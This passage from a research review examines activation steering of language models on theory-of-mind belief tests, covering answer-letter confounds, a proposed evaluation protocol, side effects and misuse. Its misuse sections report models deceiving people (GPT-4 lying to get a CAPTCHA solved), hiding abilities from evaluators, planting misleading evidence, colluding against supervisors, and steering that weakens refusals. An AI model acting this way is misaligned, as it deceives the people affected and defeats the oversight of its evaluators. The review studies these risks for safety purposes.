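| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

Qwen follows meaning more than index, unlike the other three models, which follow index more. Mistral, a later version of the model that gave Zhu and colleagues their best result, has the largest index effect. In every model, the index effect is much weaker when the options are labelled with symbols other than A/B/C. Mistral's falls from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with numbers, so most of it depends on the particular letters rather than on an abstract idea of "the third option".

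The index effect exceeded the effect on meaning even on the 309 pairs that models solved under all six keys. This check matters because the unsteered models classified only 47% to 51% of the situations correctly, where guessing would give 33%, and steering might more easily shift a model toward a particular letter when its predictions about the content are uncertain.

### Where the letter effect comes from

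To find the part of the vector responsible, the team calculated how the gap between two letters' scores responds to small changes in the activation. The gradient of that gap gives the direction that most strongly favours one letter over the other. The main gradient directions across many prompts span a subspace of 4 to 16 dimensions, depending on the model, out of several thousand. Gao and colleagues split each steering vector v into a part inside this subspace and a part at right angles to it:

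|v|² = |v_inside|² + |v_outside|²

The inside part is about 39% as long as the whole vector and has 15.4% of its squared length. Adding only the inside part kept 96.3% of the index effect, while adding only the outside part kept 1.0%. Random vectors of the same length inside the subspace had little effect, so the vector's exact direction within the subspace matters too. Removing the inside part did not reveal an effect on meaning.

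The letter effect also depends on the layer. Halfway through the models, the effect on meaning was slightly larger than the effect on index. At three-quarters depth, the effect on index was clearly larger, even after the team gave the vectors the same length at every layer.

When the team recorded the activation earlier in the prompt, at the end of the scenario and before the question and options, the index effect fell by 98.3%. The effect on meaning, already small, also fell by more than half. Avoiding the answer letters is therefore not enough to produce a vector that works.

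A better remedy was to average vectors built under each of the six keys, which cancels much of the letter signal. Rescaled to the original length, the average vector reduced how much all four models followed the index relative to the meaning, though Mistral still followed the index slightly more. Under the original key, the average vector's gain was much smaller than the original vector's (1.26 instead of 4.62), so the original vector would have looked better in a test that used only that key. But the average vector's gain was larger when the models had to answer with the word itself, such as "expected" (3.91 instead of 2.85).

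Neither vector helped the models distinguish between situations. Gao and colleagues compared matched situations, such as the chef and the engineer, and checked whether the model favoured the higher label more in the situation that warranted it. Steering with these vectors lowered the share of correctly ordered pairs by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points compared with random vectors, depending on the vector and answer format. This test is similar to the Both score, because a push that is the same in both situations can't pass it.

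### Other methods, tasks and free answers

The team repeated the NormBank test with a version of inference-time intervention (ITI), steering 32 or 48 attention heads. In the three models where this worked under the original key, the index effects under the new keys ranged from 6.26 to 7.34, and the effects on meaning ranged from −3.05 to 1.71. Steering individual heads therefore doesn't prevent the edit from following the answer letters instead of their meaning. The team left out Llama because the edit didn't raise its score on validation data even under the original key, although its best probe was 78.5% accurate.

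The results on other tasks are mixed. In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The vectors' average effect was again larger on the old letter than on the meaning under all five new keys, but for Qwen the effect on meaning was larger under every key. On Social Chemistry 101, where the model judges actions as bad, ok or good, the average effect was larger on meaning than on the old letter under all five keys. That test used earlier layers, about halfway through three of the four models, and a different steering strength. The layer might explain the result as well as the task does, since NormBank also showed a small advantage for meaning at half depth.

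Gao and colleagues then compared multiple-choice scores with free answers. They used published CAA vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth) in two Llama 2 chat models. Three language models rated 918 free answers from 0 to 10, and their ratings of a 180-answer sample correlated at 0.93 with human scores. The hallucination vector increased hallucination in both kinds of test. The refusal vector greatly increased the preference for refusal in multiple choice but had no clear effect on free answers (−0.13 points). The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the multiple-choice sycophancy score but raised the free-answer score by 1.11 points.

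In the refusal result, the multiple-choice effect stayed about the same size when the team swapped the two answer letters, so a preference for one letter does not seem to explain it. A vector can thus shift a model's choice according to the meaning of the options without changing what the model writes. VisionToM's test of answers in the models' own words is therefore valuable, even though its gains there were uneven.

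### How far this applies to belief steering

Letter-following is unlikely to explain most of Mistral's gain. Zhu and colleagues built their vectors from texts that contain no options or letters, so the vectors could not have encoded an original answer letter. Mistral's corrected answers also did not favour either letter. The ten heads that best separated the four combinations of labels are in layers 12 to 16 of 32, no deeper than the point where the effect of NormBank vectors still followed meaning slightly more than letter.

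However, building a vector from text without letters does not guarantee that a gain follows the meaning, since DeepSeek's vectors came from the same kind of text. A belief direction can overlap by chance with directions that favour a letter, or it can disturb a model whose choice between letters was already unstable.

For CAA, the risk that a gain follows the answer format depends on whether the texts used to build the vector listed the answer options and whether the completions included a letter. Llama-2-13B-chat's gain on Forward Belief is less doubtful than most, because always choosing the same letter could not produce it and the edit was early, at layer 12 of 40.

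### Choosing where to read the signal

Researchers questioned the reliability of steering before this work. According to Gao and colleagues, Daniel Tan and colleagues showed in 2024 that steering is sensitive to the input, can depend on spurious features, and can fail when test data differ from the data used to build the vector. Itamar Pres and colleagues argued the same year for evaluations with matched contexts and explicit baselines. More recent studies have tried to explain why some vectors work better than others.

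In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only the text and position from which they took activations. To make a model use many emojis, for example, a researcher can record activations from a request for emojis or from an answer full of them. Across three models and four kinds of task, vectors from the last token of the request succeeded 47.6% of the time, compared with 19.8% for vectors averaged over the answer alone. Vectors from the last token of a text containing both the request and the answer succeeded 24.8% of the time. These rates are the best from a search over layers and steering strengths, so they indicate potential more than typical performance.

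The belief statements of Zhu and colleagues resemble that last condition, because the text states the belief before the experimenter reads the activation. A stronger belief direction might exist just before the model states the belief. But in a multiple-choice prompt, Gao and colleagues found most of the letter signal at that same point. One solution would be to read the activation at the end of an unfinished sentence with no answer options, such as "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains". Neither team tested this on beliefs.

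### Whether the model uses the edited belief

Even an edit that follows meaning might only push the model towards certain words, without changing anything it uses in later reasoning. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) first studied a case where they could distinguish the two effects. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then altered the internal value of one written state without changing the visible text. The model applied the next move to the altered value in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match.

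Ordinary steering vectors didn't behave like this. Shih and colleagues built function vectors, which average the outputs of a few attention heads, to make Qwen2.5-7B put verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B translate into Spanish. The vectors produced 54% and 82% of the effect of replacing the model's activations at every later layer with its own activations from a correct prompt. But they were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural difference in activations between prompts that did and didn't demonstrate the task. When scaled to that natural length, they produced less than 2% of the effect. In another test, the team changed which label stood for which answer, and the steering effect did not reverse with the labels, in line with the NormBank results. The length comparison covered only one task and one layer per model, in settings chosen because steering worked well there.

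For beliefs, a natural equivalent of the next move is revision in response to new information. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coin tosses. The researchers edited a model's activations once, at the end of a record of tosses, so that it predicted heads as often as if it had read a different record. After sixteen new tosses, Llama-3.1-8B kept at most 12% of the difference made by the edit and Qwen3-8B at most 24%, although both kept over 40% of the difference made by reading different records. An unrelated passage of the same length didn't remove the edit's effect. Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model with a different architecture, kept 40% of the edit's effect in one setting, compared with 29% for real records. A model edited to give the same answer as it would after reading a different record can therefore respond very differently to new evidence.

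Most belief steering has the opposite weakness, because it keeps adding the vector while the model answers. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe this kind of steering as a change in the model's prior, which adds the same amount to the log-odds of a behaviour whatever the prompt contains:

log-odds after steering = prior log-odds + effect of steering + evidence in the prompt

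The fitted model predicted the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B on prompts about personality traits with an average correlation of 0.98 on held-out data. If belief steering works the same way, adding a sentence in which Noor tastes the milk and recognises almond would not remove the push towards oat milk. The new sentence would have to outweigh that push, and it might not if the steering is strong.

### A test for a theory-of-mind steering claim

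A test could address these problems by combining the checks above with the photograph stories. It would need only a few hundred story pairs and access to the model's answer probabilities.

1. **Fit and freeze the vector.** Use one set of stories to build the vector and another to choose the heads or layer and the strength. The test stories should have new plots and, ideally, a different template. List no options in the texts used for fitting. After this step, nothing about the edit may change.
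2. **Print the options in the same order in both versions of a story.** The correct letters then differ between the true-belief and false-belief versions, so a model that always chooses one letter scores zero on Both, not about 50% as it can on BigToM.
3. **Change the answer format.** Reverse which letter describes the old state, reverse the row order separately, and repeat everything with X/Y and 1/2. That gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 formats. If d₁ is the change in the log-odds of a over b when a describes the old state, and d₂ is the change when b describes it, then the effect on meaning is (d₁ − d₂)/2 and the effect on the letter is (d₁ + d₂)/2. With d₁ = 1.5 and d₂ = −0.5, for example, these are 1.0 and 0.5.
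4. **Compare the two versions of each story.** Calculate the effect on meaning separately for each. If they are equal, the vector simply pushes towards the old state. Also count the pairs in which the model leans more towards the old state when the character missed the change than when she saw it. A constant push can raise Both by removing a bias, but it can't change this count.
5. **Run the controls.** Use at least 20 random vectors of the same length, the vector with its sign reversed, and the photograph stories. Report the vector's length relative to the natural difference between the model's activations on the two versions.
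6. **Add new evidence and ask about actions.** In one set of false-belief stories, let the character discover the change before the question. In another, add an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The steered model should update the belief only in the first set. It should also predict actions that fit the belief it reports.
7. **Collect free answers.** Remove the options, and have people who don't know which answers came from the steered model judge both versions of each story.
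8. **Compare steering with a prompt.** Put some of the labelled stories used for fitting into the prompt of the unsteered model, and give it the same test.

The number of pairs matters because the differences between formats may be small. A Both score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points with 100 pairs and 2.5 points with 400.

| Claim | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Steering improves the test score | Both rises more than with any of the random vectors |
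| The gain follows meaning | The effect on meaning exceeds the effect on the letter with every set of symbols |
| Steering exposes a distinction the model already makes | Both rises, but the count in step 4 stays the same |
| Steering improves the distinction itself | The count in step 4 also rises |
| The model reasons from the edited belief | Predicted actions fit it, and it changes when the character learns something new |
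| The gain extends beyond multiple choice | Free answers improve across both versions of the stories |

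## Side effects and misuse

Belief steering can make a model treat informed people as ignorant, damage abilities unrelated to beliefs, help someone manipulate others, and lead people to trust a model more than they should. Theory-of-mind experiments measured the first risk directly and tested a small part of the second. The evidence on refusals, persuasion and deception comes from other kinds of steering or from unsteered models, so applying it to belief steering is an inference.

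### How common false beliefs must be

BigToM has equal numbers of true-belief and false-belief stories, but the mix may be very different in ordinary use. Suppose a company's assistant answers 1,000 questions about whether colleagues think a rescheduled meeting is at the old or the new time. Zhu and colleagues measured Mistral's Forward Belief accuracy as 0.95 on true beliefs and 0.33 on false ones before steering, and 0.85 and 0.66 after. At those accuracies, the expected number of errors depends on how many colleagues missed the change.

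| Share who missed the change | Errors, unsteered | Errors, steered |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81 | 160 |
| 10% | 112 | 169 |
| 20% | 174 | 188 |
| 30% | 236 | 207 |
| 50% | 360 | 245 |

At 5%, steering nearly doubles the errors. It corrects about 17 answers for people who missed the change but makes 95 wrong for people who didn't. With or without steering, the model makes more errors than the 50 that would result from assuming everyone knows the new time.

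If L is the accuracy lost on true beliefs, G the accuracy gained on false beliefs and p the share of false-belief cases, steering reduces total errors when pG > (1 − p)L, or

p > L / (L + G)

For Mistral, the threshold is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.33), or about 23%. Each accuracy comes from 100 stories, so sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 35%. The estimate is also about 23% if formatting errors are ignored. Steering corrected 20 false-belief answers that had stated the wrong belief or none, and it made six true-belief answers state an outdated belief, which gives 6 / (6 + 20).

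Other tasks have different thresholds. When Mistral is steered with each task's own direction, its threshold is 27% on Forward Action and 58% on Backward Belief, where steering lowered accuracy on true beliefs more than it raised accuracy on false ones. These calculations assume that accuracy on BigToM carries over to the workplace, which is doubtful.

One kind of error may also do more harm than the other. If overlooking a colleague's false belief is k times as harmful as wrongly assuming one, the threshold becomes L / (L + kG). With k = 5, steering Mistral is worthwhile once about 6% of colleagues have missed the change. Such a high k might be reasonable for an assistant that only sends reminders, since an unnecessary reminder does little harm, but it might not be for one that advises a negotiator, because wrongly assuming that the other side doesn't know something could ruin a deal.

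If steering makes a model underestimate what its user knows, it might make its answers less accurate. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) cites evidence that language models give less accurate answers to users who seem less knowledgeable. The belief-steering experiments used stories about third parties, so they don't show whether steering has this effect.

### Damage to other abilities

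Steering left Mistral's scores on MMLU and three other general tests almost unchanged. But knowledge and reasoning tests may be a poor place to look for side effects. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to reduce refusals, hallucinations or bias, using five methods that included contrastive activation addition (CAA). They then measured changes in everything else across 18 datasets, and summarised them as

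entanglement = √[ (1/n) Σ (steered score − unsteered score)² ]

where the sum covers the n datasets that the edit was not meant to affect. Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling, but the average can still hide a severe local failure. If one score out of 16 falls by 40 points and the others stay the same, entanglement is only 10 points.

Entanglement was always below 2% for reasoning. It was highest for social behaviours and for judgements about morality and politics, exceeding 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and reaching about 5% in the other two models. The social behaviours included agreeing uncritically with users, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. Performance on these behaviours fell by up to 76%. Steering against hallucinations also shifted political views by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model.

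Siu and colleagues suggest that models pack many features into a limited number of dimensions, so moving along one direction disturbs unrelated features. They present this as a hypothesis, and their experiments don't establish it. They also didn't steer beliefs, but if belief vectors behave like the vectors they tested, an unchanged MMLU score is weak evidence about whether steering has made the model more flattering or more likely to encourage dependence. These side effects would be especially awkward for an edit meant to improve social understanding.

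Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) found losses on MMLU in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*. They used CAA to steer the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 towards traits such as extraversion, honesty and power-seeking. At a strength of 2, vectors built from a single pair of examples lowered the MMLU score by 31% in the smaller model and 60% in the larger one. With 89 pairs, the smaller model scored 4% above its baseline, while the larger one still scored 8% below. Using more examples averages out features unrelated to the trait, but the benefit levelled off at around 80 to 100 examples.

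In the same experiments, the 70-billion-parameter model's answers stayed coherent at steering strengths that made the smaller model's answers deteriorate. Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models resist damage better, but their MMLU results suggest the opposite. A developer therefore can't assume that a vector that seems harmless in a 7-billion-parameter model will be harmless in a larger one, or that fluent answers mean the model's knowledge is intact.

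The team also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. For the smaller model, even a steering strength of 1 raised the perplexity of the unsteered model's own answers on almost every topic. Some increase is unavoidable, because a vector that changes answers makes the old answers less likely. But perplexity also rose on questions about traits that the vector wasn't meant to affect.

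Calibration can suffer too. A model is well calibrated if, for example, answers that it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Suppose a model assigns a 20% probability to Noor having missed the milk swap, and that in similar stories the character misses the change 20% of the time. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, the probability becomes

0.25 × e² / (1 + 0.25 × e²) ≈ 0.65

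Steering may make a model treat an unlikely event as likely. At the right strength, it could instead improve the calibration of a model biased towards the facts. The main belief-steering experiments scored answers only as right or wrong, so their results can't show which effect occurred.

Steering doesn't have to harm calibration. Miao and colleagues trained their CORAL probe to predict the gap between the probability a model gives each option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Correcting for the predicted gaps raised accuracy by an average of 10% in three 7-billion-parameter models and reduced calibration error by 50%. On four benchmarks that the probe had not seen, none of which tests false beliefs, the average improvements were 14% and 49%. CORAL's corrections vary with the question and the option, whereas a belief vector is constant, so adding a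 belief vector may not have the same benefit.

### Weakened refusals

Steering a model towards an unrelated and apparently harmless trait can weaken its training to refuse harmful requests. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait and model, steering increased the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers by up to 57% or reduced it by up to 50%. In one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering towards "self-awareness" raised the rate from 4% to 42%. The size of the effect correlated with how closely the steering vector aligned with the direction that controls refusals inside the model.

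Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found similar harm and a way to undo most of it. They steered three models for self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The table shows the average percentage of attempts that got a harmful answer.

| Version of the model | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
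| Unsteered | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Steered | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Steered, known refusal direction removed from the vector | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Steered, with Li and Kasneci's correction | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Removing the known refusal direction from the vector helped little, except in the 14-billion-parameter model. Li and Kasneci instead learned which part of the vector caused the harm and removed that. They required the corrected vector to keep most of its intended effect and not to make the model refuse more harmless requests. With this correction, two models became safer than their unsteered versions, and the third was nearly as safe as it was without steering.

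Neither study tested a belief vector. A vector that distinguishes a character's knowledge from the facts may have little overlap with the refusal direction, and steering only a few attention heads may disturb refusals less than steering a whole layer. But self-awareness has no obvious connection to refusals either, so a developer has to test each vector. Measuring a vector's overlap with the known refusal direction is a useful first check, but it can't replace testing the steered model's behaviour, because removing that overlap left most of the harm in two of the three models.

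### Helping and manipulating people

Someone who knows that Noor wrongly believes the pitcher contains oat milk can warn her or exploit her mistake. Both uses depend on the same inference, so a model that makes it more reliably becomes more useful for both.

Street describes several possible benefits. A user who asks for help with a tax return may want an adviser, help with the form or an explanation of how taxes work, and a model that infers which one can help without a long exchange. A tutor can adjust the difficulty of an explanation and leave out what the student already knows. A model that recognises distress can respond more appropriately in education, elderly care or psychological support. Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, adds that better models of people could improve simulations in social science.

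These benefits depend on accurate inferences. In one of Street's examples, a user complains about their boss, and an assistant with access to their email wrongly concludes that they want to resign. A small improvement on a two-option test wouldn't justify giving a model that kind of authority.

Theory of mind can also protect people from deception. *AVCORP* (2026) defines deception as intentionally leading someone to form or keep a belief that the deceiver thinks is false, to advance the deceiver's own goal. It combines theory of mind with theories of communication to identify and resist deception. An investigator has to work out what the deceiver wants the target to believe and how the deceiver sees the investigator. The drawback is that deception and detection can escalate, since a better deceiver will anticipate the investigator's reasoning.

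The same definition explains why theory of mind matters for misuse. Planning to make someone believe something false requires an understanding of their beliefs, but giving them false information by accident does not. Street recalls a case in which GPT-4 persuaded a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out software, by claiming to have a visual impairment. A model that can infer what a user hasn't heard can also deceive them by choosing what to leave out, which is harder to notice.

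Privacy is another concern. Nguyen cites a 2024 study in which language models inferred people's age, gender, education and economic status from their writing, even after an attempt to anonymise it. Other researchers trained linear probes to read a model's internal representation of its user, with about 80% accuracy on real conversations. They were designing a dashboard to make chatbots more transparent and give users more control, but an advertiser or fraudster could use the same information to choose targets. Nguyen expects better theory of mind to extend such inferences to beliefs and preferences, and thinks it could also help AI agents exploit one another or collude against their supervisors.

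Experiments with games suggest that deceptive skill grows with general ability. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes Hoodwinked, a game in which players try to identify a killer. As the killer, GPT-4 avoided detection more often than smaller models did. In Werewolf, another social deduction game, a system built on GPT-4 won as often in the deceptive role as human players did. Neither result isolates theory of mind, because GPT-4 also writes better, remembers more of the conversation and plans further ahead than the smaller models.

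Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) separated these abilities more carefully in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about the proposals. The proposals have nine effects in total, and the target initially doesn't know four of them. Revealing everything leads the target to choose a proposal the persuader doesn't want, while revealing two particular facts leads it to choose the one the persuader wants. The persuader therefore has to know what the target already knows and what it values.

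In the first experiment, the target was a program that updated its preferences rationally, answered questions truthfully and ignored rhetoric. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did very well when it could see the target's knowledge and values, but no better than chance when it had to ask about them. People did moderately well in both conditions. The model seems able to use information about a mind but not to plan how to get it.

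With human targets, however, o3 was more persuasive than human persuaders, both when people played an assigned role and when the team measured changes in their real beliefs. Its lead was statistically significant only when the persuaders could see information about the target's mental state. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people through rhetoric and other general strategies, without working out what a particular person thinks. A model with a low theory-of-mind score may therefore still be able to manipulate people.

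These results don't show whether belief steering would make a model more persuasive. If a model's main weakness is identifying what people know, better inferences could bring it closer to o3's strong performance when mental states were visible. But o3 failed at asking the right questions and planning over several turns, whereas belief steering changes answers about a story that already contains the relevant facts. The closest evidence is that CoSToM received higher ratings for persuasive dialogue, but Li and colleagues achieved this by training the model's weights.

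Agents can also persuade through actions, without conversation. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether AI agents can plan actions that lead others to hold particular beliefs. For example, an agent trying to blame another for its own misconduct might plant misleading evidence and hide evidence of what happened. The results suggest that the best current models can plan such actions, but are more likely to succeed when the task involves no deception. That is mildly encouraging for uses such as making sure that everyone on a team has seen an important notice.

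Belief steering probably adds little misuse risk at present. It requires access to a model's internal activity, which in practice usually means an open model, and anyone with that access can also fine-tune the model to manipulate people. They could also prompt a much stronger commercial system. Steering would add more risk if it substantially improved open models' ability to track real people's beliefs during a conversation, which experiments so far haven't shown.

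### False assurance

A higher score can mislead people about what a model can do. A company could truthfully advertise that steering doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs, even to customers who would see nearly twice as many total errors with steering. Someone might also take the score as a measure of general social competence and trust the model to counsel users or mediate disputes, tasks that BigToM doesn't test.

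Even without steering, progress on related tasks can give the impression that a model's theory of mind has improved. In *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Aoshima and Akiyama (2025) compared a series of open models and found that reading comprehension had improved without a comparable gain in theory of mind. They argue that safety evaluations should measure theory of mind because it bears on whether apparently deceptive behaviour reflects a hidden intention.

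Whether such an evaluation should include steering depends on its purpose. If the aim is to find out whether a deployed assistant notices users' mistakes, the evaluator should test it as users will encounter it, because adding a vector tuned on the benchmark would hide a weakness that users will still face. If the aim is to estimate how capable a misused model could become, testing only the unsteered version may underestimate the danger. Mistral answered both versions of a story correctly in 31% of pairs without steering and 58% with it, so an evaluator who treated 50% as a warning level would reach opposite conclusions from the two tests.

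The second problem is worse if a model can deliberately underperform. Nguyen cites demonstrations in which language models misled evaluators about their abilities, and warns that a misaligned model might hide its theory of mind in the same way. Steering could help evaluators uncover such hidden abilities. But they would still need to check that a higher score didn't come from a shift towards one kind of answer, and the ability might be there even if the score didn't rise.

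A gain on a fixed test may also not carry over to ordinary use. Hao and colleagues tried their trait vectors on 540 new questions designed to resemble real use. The vectors had no obvious effect on the intended trait, but stronger steering still made the answers less coherent. A belief vector that improves BigToM scores could likewise have side effects in ordinary conversation without the benefits.

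### Conditional steering and other safeguards

Conditional steering applies a vector only when the input seems to need it. In the version that Siu and colleagues tested, the procedure compares the model's activation on the prompt, a, with a reference direction, c, and adds the vector only if

cos(a, c) > τ

where τ is a threshold set on example prompts. For refusals, conditional steering was about as effective as steering without limits, with side effects close to those of more cautious steering. For hallucinations, it was usually the most effective option and added only minor side effects. For bias, it did poorly, because the bias questions looked so much like ordinary instructions that the vector was often applied when it shouldn't have been. It also left some serious damage in place. Conditional steering against one type of hallucination still made Llama-3.1-8B more biased, less reliable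 on moral questions and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

For belief steering, such a condition has the same limit as the selective method in *Mechanist*. It could leave answers to unrelated questions unchanged, but it could not prevent overcorrection. To steer only when Noor missed the swap, the system would have to detect whether she saw it, and a system that could do this reliably could answer the question without steering.

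Limits on strength also help. By default, Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that changed the model's next-word probabilities on ordinary instructions too much. They measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(word) · log [ P(word) / Q(word) ]

where P and Q are the probabilities from the two versions of the model, and set the limit at an average of 0.1. If steering lowered the probability of one word from 0.9 to 0.7 and raised that of the only alternative from 0.1 to 0.3, for example, D would be 0.12, slightly too high. Removing the limit made steering more effective against refusals and hallucinations, but often more than doubled the side effects. A belief vector could still pass this check and treat informed people as ignorant, because ordinary instructions rarely ask what someone believes.

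Steering is also unreliable as a safeguard. Nguyen lists it among the methods that might reduce the risks of theory of mind while preserving its usefulness, but Hao and colleagues found that a search algorithm could generate inputs that reversed a steering vector's effect. Such inputs are unlikely to arise naturally, but someone trying to misuse a model could search for them.

Paired testing addresses overcorrection most directly, provided that developers use the results to choose the strength. For each strength α, they can measure accuracy on both kinds of story and calculate the expected error rate in the setting where they plan to use the model:

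error(α) = p · [1 − FB(α)] + (1 − p) · [1 − TB(α)]

For the meeting assistant with p = 0.05, no steering is the better of Mistral's two settings. Developers who don't know p can estimate it from a sample of real cases, or check whether the chosen strength reduces errors for every plausible value of p.
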